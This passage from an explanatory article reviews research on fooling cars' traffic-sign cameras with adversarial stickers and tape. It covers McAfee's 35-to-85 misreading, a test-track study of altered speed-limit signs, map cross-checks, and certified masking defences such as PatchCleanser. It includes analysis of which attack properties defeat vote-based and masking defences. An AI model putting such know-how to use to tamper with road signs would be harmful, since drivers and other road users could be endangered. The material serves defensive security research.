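- showing a false one: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Detection moments | Hiding a sign, 90% success at each | Showing a false sign, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With twenty detection moments, a strong hiding attack usually fails and a very weak false sign usually works. Wang's team consider two to five moments realistic, because a sign stays in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars needed no more than one second to store it. A shorter glimpse might also be enough. If a single frame were enough, a camera taking 20 frames per second would have 20 detection moments every second.

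Successive frames are not independent, however. If an attack worked either in all frames of an approach or in none, the number of moments wouldn't matter and the chances would stay at 90% and 10%. The true figures lie between these and the ones that assume independence.

Whether the attack has a weak spot along the approach matters more. In a separate test on research models, the team found that a version of RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly 100% of frames from 20 to 30 m away, but in 10% from 5 to 10 m. The average over all distances was 56.8%. The team's formula multiplies the success rates along the approach, which gave a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign the whole way.

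Spatial memorization alone can't explain the results for the four cars. The one car without it read only stop signs, and none of the attacks worked on it. The car that failed to display the stop sign did store stop signs in the memory test. Storing a sign should make it harder to hide, but differences between the cars' detectors and the ones the team used to compute the attacks may well matter more.

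### Which case a 35 read as 85 resembles

McAfee's tape changed the number on a sign that the camera was supposed to find, rather than hiding the sign or creating a new one. Wang's team did not test this kind of attack on the cars, but they point out that its outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one.

Suppose that at each detection moment the system stores 85 with probability *a*, stores 35 with probability *b*, or stores nothing. If it keeps the first number it stores, and the approach is long enough for it to store one, the chance of ending up with 85 is *a* / (*a* + *b*). With *a* at 10% and *b* at 90%, that is 10%. The chance is the same if the system keeps the last number instead. In both cases, having more moments doesn't change the attacker's chance of success, whereas it raises that chance with a false sign and lowers it with hiding.

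This changes if the probabilities depend on distance, as they probably do for a small strip, which covers more of the camera's pixels as the car gets closer. Suppose the camera reads 85 in 10% of cases from far away and in 80% from nearby, and otherwise reads 35. A system that keeps its first reading would display 85 in 10% of cases, while one that replaces it with each new reading would end up displaying 85 in 80%. Keeping the first reading is safer for a sign that the camera reads correctly from far away. But distant readings are often less accurate, so a manufacturer has good reason to prefer later ones.

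Other systems take a vote, and the one Mishra and colleagues built uses the last five readings. If the readings are independent and have only two possible values, a strip that makes the camera read 85 in 30% of frames would win the vote 16% of the time, and one that works in 70% of frames would win it 84% of the time. Voting therefore suppresses weak attacks and strengthens those that work more than half the time. If the wrong readings are split between 85, 55 and 45, the correct number can win with fewer than half of the votes, so it helps the attacker to produce the same wrong reading consistently.

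Nobody outside Mobileye knows which rule the 2016 Teslas followed, but the wrong number reached the display.

### Altered speed limits on a test track

The most relevant road test of misread numbers is from 2019. Engineers at Harman, a car electronics supplier, drove a car with a commercial sign-reading system around a track in the Negev desert. They tested it on complete speed limit signs printed with altered shades of grey, not on signs with stickers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that about 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and the successful ones did so on almost every lap. The laps covered speeds from 30 to 70 km/h, different lane positions and several hours of changing daylight.

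The engineers had no access to the car's software. They generated the signs using their own network, displayed about 1,500 of them on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 m away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a second network. About 100 signs fooled that network in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean version correctly. The team chose by hand which of those to print. The 40% therefore applies to a small group of promising signs. Before the project, the engineers had expected fewer than 5% of their attacks to transfer.

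The team also counted an unexpected reaction as a success, such as when a sign made the system freeze for about a minute. Freezing is a real fault, but the driver would see no new limit rather than a wrong one. If the car ignored an altered sign, the team counted that as a failure.

Harman's 40% success rate and the 6.67% in Wang's tests can't be compared directly. Harman tried to change the number the system read and screened 1,500 candidates, while Wang's team tried to hide signs and used 12 attack patterns without such a search. The cars were also from different generations. But the track test shows that a wrong reading can get through a commercial system's processing lap after lap, so McAfee's result was not a one-off.

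### Checking the number against a map

A car could compare the camera's reading with the speed limit that a digital map lists for the road. Wang's team looked for evidence of this in the websites and manuals of the 13 brands with sign-reading cameras. For 12 of them, the team found mention only of the camera. Manufacturers may leave out such details, but we can't assume that a map check would correct a misreading caused by tape. Nor can map checks explain why the attacks on the four cars failed, because those tests took place on the roof of a parking garage, where no map lists signs.

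How much a map helps depends on what the car does when the map and the camera disagree. Suppose the map lists 35 and the camera reads 85. A car that always uses the map's limit is safe from the tape, but it would also ignore a temporary limit of 25 at roadworks. A car that takes the lower number gets both cases right. It would still be vulnerable to an attack that lowers the limit, such as a 65 misread as 35, which might make a car with automatic speed control slow down sharply in fast traffic. It would also display the old limit if the authorities had raised it since the last map update.

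Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can also target the rule for combining several sources. For example, an attacker who falsified the satellite signal could make the car look up the wrong road. That takes far more equipment and skill than sticking a strip of tape on a sign, so even a simple map check would make the attack much harder.

### How masking defences certify an answer

Other defences try to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Masking defences are the most relevant to small stickers because they come with a proof that applies to every patch up to a certain size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a well-known one, which covers each part of the picture in turn so that at some point it hides the patch.

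Take a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and a square patch of at most 5 by 5, about 2.4% of the picture. The defence uses 36 square masks, each 9 pixels wide, in six rows and six columns. Neighbouring masks start no more than five pixels apart, so any patch that sticks out of one mask lies completely inside another. The defence then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier 36 times, each time with a different mask over the picture.
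2. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
3. If not, take each mask that led to a minority answer, and leave it in place while adding every mask in turn as a second one. If the answer never changes, return it.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

To certify a picture, researchers take a clean copy whose correct label they know and run the classifier on it with every pair of masks. There are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 cases in which both masks are the same, or 666 in total. If the classifier is right every time, no patch within the size limit can make the defence return a wrong answer, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

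The proof relies on at least one mask completely hiding the patch that somebody adds to a certified picture. With that mask, the patched picture is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so the classifier answers correctly. That rules out a unanimous wrong answer in step 2. A wrong minority answer can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then answers correctly. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority, and it passes step 3 because its mask already hides the patch. The defence therefore never reaches step 4 with a wrong majority.

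A reduction experiment gives an upper bound on the number of stickers an attack needs, while a certificate of this kind gives a lower bound by proving that one sticker within the size limit is not enough to make that defended classifier misread that picture.

On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of the test pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reaches 75.5% with only one round of masking. It places the masks so that exactly six of them hide any given patch, and if the answers disagree, it returns the one that appears exactly six times. It isn't clear what stops an attacker from making a wrong answer appear six times too, so the higher figure warrants some caution.

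### Why speed limits are the hardest case

Results on ImageNet are a poor guide to traffic signs, because a missing square that leaves a dog recognisable may make a speed limit sign unrecognisable. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 German signs, using the masks described above for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. With a small network trained in the normal way, they could certify only 1.7% of the signs, and none of the 651 speed limit signs. A single mask caused errors in about 3% of cases when it was near the edge of the picture, and in 50% to 59% when it was over the centre.

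The geometry of an American 35 mph sign explains why. A mask 9 pixels wide covers 28% of the picture's width and height. On a sign measuring 24 by 30 inches, it covers about 6.8 by 8.4 inches, enough to hide most of a first digit 6 inches wide and 10 inches tall. The sign then shows a 5 after an unreadable digit, so 35 and 85 look the same. Covering only the left half of the digit hardly helps tell them apart, because the right halves of a 3 and an 8 look the same.

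Smaller masks would hide less of the sign. McAfee's two-inch strip is about 2.7 pixels long in such a picture and could touch four pixels, so masks 4 pixels wide might be enough. But the defence would then need 841 masks, and certifying one picture would take about 354,000 runs of the classifier instead of 666. Black digits are a further problem, because the masks in Saxena's study set pixels to zero, which normally means black. Two small black squares could fill both gaps on the left of a 3 and make it look very like an 8, yet the picture can be certified only if the classifier still reads 35.

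A sign can fail the test without being vulnerable to a single patch, because the test is stricter than any one attack. But only the first digit distinguishes 35 from 85, so no classifier can tell the two signs apart when a mask hides it.

Saxena and colleagues got much better results by training the networks on pictures that already had two masks on them, often near the centre. For the larger of their two networks, ResNet-50, the figures were:

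| Signs read correctly | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean, with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| With a patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| With a patch, with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against any single patch | 4.8% | 60.0% |

With normal training, the defence made the results on patched signs slightly worse, because the network misread so many masked pictures. Training the network on masked pictures fixed that and raised the certified share to 60%.

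The team doesn't say how many speed limit signs are in that 60%. It could be none, because 1,349 of the 2,000 pictures show other signs and 60% is only 1,200 pictures. Training probably doesn't help much when a digit is completely hidden. The tests also used digital patches. The attacker designed them to fool the undefended network, so the 85.7% might be lower against someone who knew about the defence, though the certified 60% would not be.

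### What several separate stickers do to the proof

PatchCleanser's basic guarantee assumes a single patch. If an attacker puts one small sticker in the top left corner of a sign and another in the bottom right, no single mask hides both, and the proof fails at its first step. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, explain that defending against two patches in the same way takes up to four masks at once. The table uses the 36 masks from the example and assumes that each further sticker adds two more:

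| Separate stickers | Masks at once | Cases to check per picture | Largest area hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 666 | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 82,251 | 32% |
| 4 | 8 | About 145 million | 63% |

Besides the computing time, the classifier has to recognise the sign correctly with a third or more of it hidden, and normally trained networks mostly failed with a sixth hidden. Four tiny stickers far apart can therefore be harder to defend against than one sticker with the same total area. The difficulty depends on how many masks it takes to hide all the stickers, so three close together on one digit may count as one patch.

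The certificate is also limited on the road because it applies to clean pictures with known labels, and a car can't tell whether the sign ahead is clean. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an attack changes the classifier's answer for a certified picture, the altered picture can't pass the same test. Their method can certify some altered pictures, and reached 35.1% on ImageNet for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the picture.

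Defences without a proven guarantee also struggle with several plain stickers. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, give two reasons. Many defences detect a patch by its busy texture, which a plain black or white sticker doesn't have. Others find the spot that dominates the classifier's decision and mask it. This works for a single colourful patch, but stickers that act in combination with the rest of the sign may produce no such spot. For one altered speed limit sign, the classifier's decision depended on nearly the whole sign, so masking the important area would have erased the sign.

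To test this, they bought six American road signs and put RP2-style black and white stickers on them, targeting 15 wrong answers for each sign. They photographed all 90 altered signs from the front, and LISA-CNN misread every one. Of four existing defences, one corrected none of the errors. The best, a filter that smooths the picture, corrected 38% of them but also made the classifier misread a third of the clean signs.

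Zhao and Stamm then tried to undo the stickers by changing the colours inside suspicious areas or filling those areas in from their surroundings. The result depended heavily on what the defender knew:

| What the defender knew | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Where the stickers were | 92% |
| Only the method used to compute them | 70% |
| Nothing | 41% |

In the first case, the best method turned black areas white and white areas black. In the second, the defender ran the attack on each likely sign to find where the stickers would probably be. In the third, the defence made 100 copies of the picture, repaired random small squares covering 62.5% of each, and combined the classifier's answers. This took about 0.4 seconds per picture, which is far too slow to run on every frame, but a car could run it once per sign.

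A car on the road is in the third situation. An attacker could also choose stickers that survive random repairs, which Zhao and Stamm did not test. Correcting 41% of the errors may still be useful when a system combines several readings. Suppose stickers fool the classifier in every frame and a defence lowers that to 59% of frames. The wrong answer then wins a majority vote of five readings about 67% of the time, assuming the readings are independent and the remaining readings all give the correct number. The same defence would help much more against a weaker attack. If it lowered the error rate from 60% to 35%, the wrong answer would win 24% of these votes instead of 68%.

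### Training with descriptions of signs

LAMDA, a training method developed by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, changes only how the classifier learns, so it takes no extra time in the car. First, a model that handles both pictures and text writes a short description of each type of sign, including features such as its shape, colours and number. A second model turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers. The classifier then learns to match each picture to the description of the right sign as well as to its label. The training uses no altered signs, and the two text models aren't needed once it is finished.

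The team tested LAMDA on a real 35 mph sign. They computed an RP2 attack consisting of two horizontal bars, printed the bars on paper and attached them to the sign. They then photographed the sign from 0.76, 2.03, 2.92 and 4.58 m away and ran the photographs through four networks, for 16 readings in total. The networks got 6 of the 16 right with ordinary training and 12 with LAMDA.

The number of correct readings doubled, but the 16 readings come from only four distances and one set of bars. If the bars happen to suit one kind of training, all 16 readings are affected. The team's much larger digital tests with RP2 showed smaller gains, of about 2 to 8 percentage points, across four networks and two collections of signs. Still, LAMDA was the only one of ten methods that improved accuracy for every combination of network, attack and collection. Compressing the pictures as JPEG files, for instance,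 raised one network's accuracy on altered German signs by 8.7 points and lowered another's by 9.0.

The descriptions seem to matter. When the team replaced them with irrelevant text, accuracy on signs with adversarial shadows was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, whereas the real descriptions had made it 12.5 points higher. But the descriptions of a 35 and an 85 differ only in the number. Part of the training also treats signs with similar names as partly alike, which might even bring the two closer together. The bar test doesn't settle this, because the team reports how many readings were correct but not which wrong answers the networks gave.

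The two bars covered about 19% of the sign, roughly 90 times the share that McAfee's tape covered, so the test gives little evidence about very small marks. It also took place at such close range that a roadside sign would already have left the assumed camera's view. The team computed the bars on another network and left attacks computed directly against the LAMDA-trained classifier to future work.
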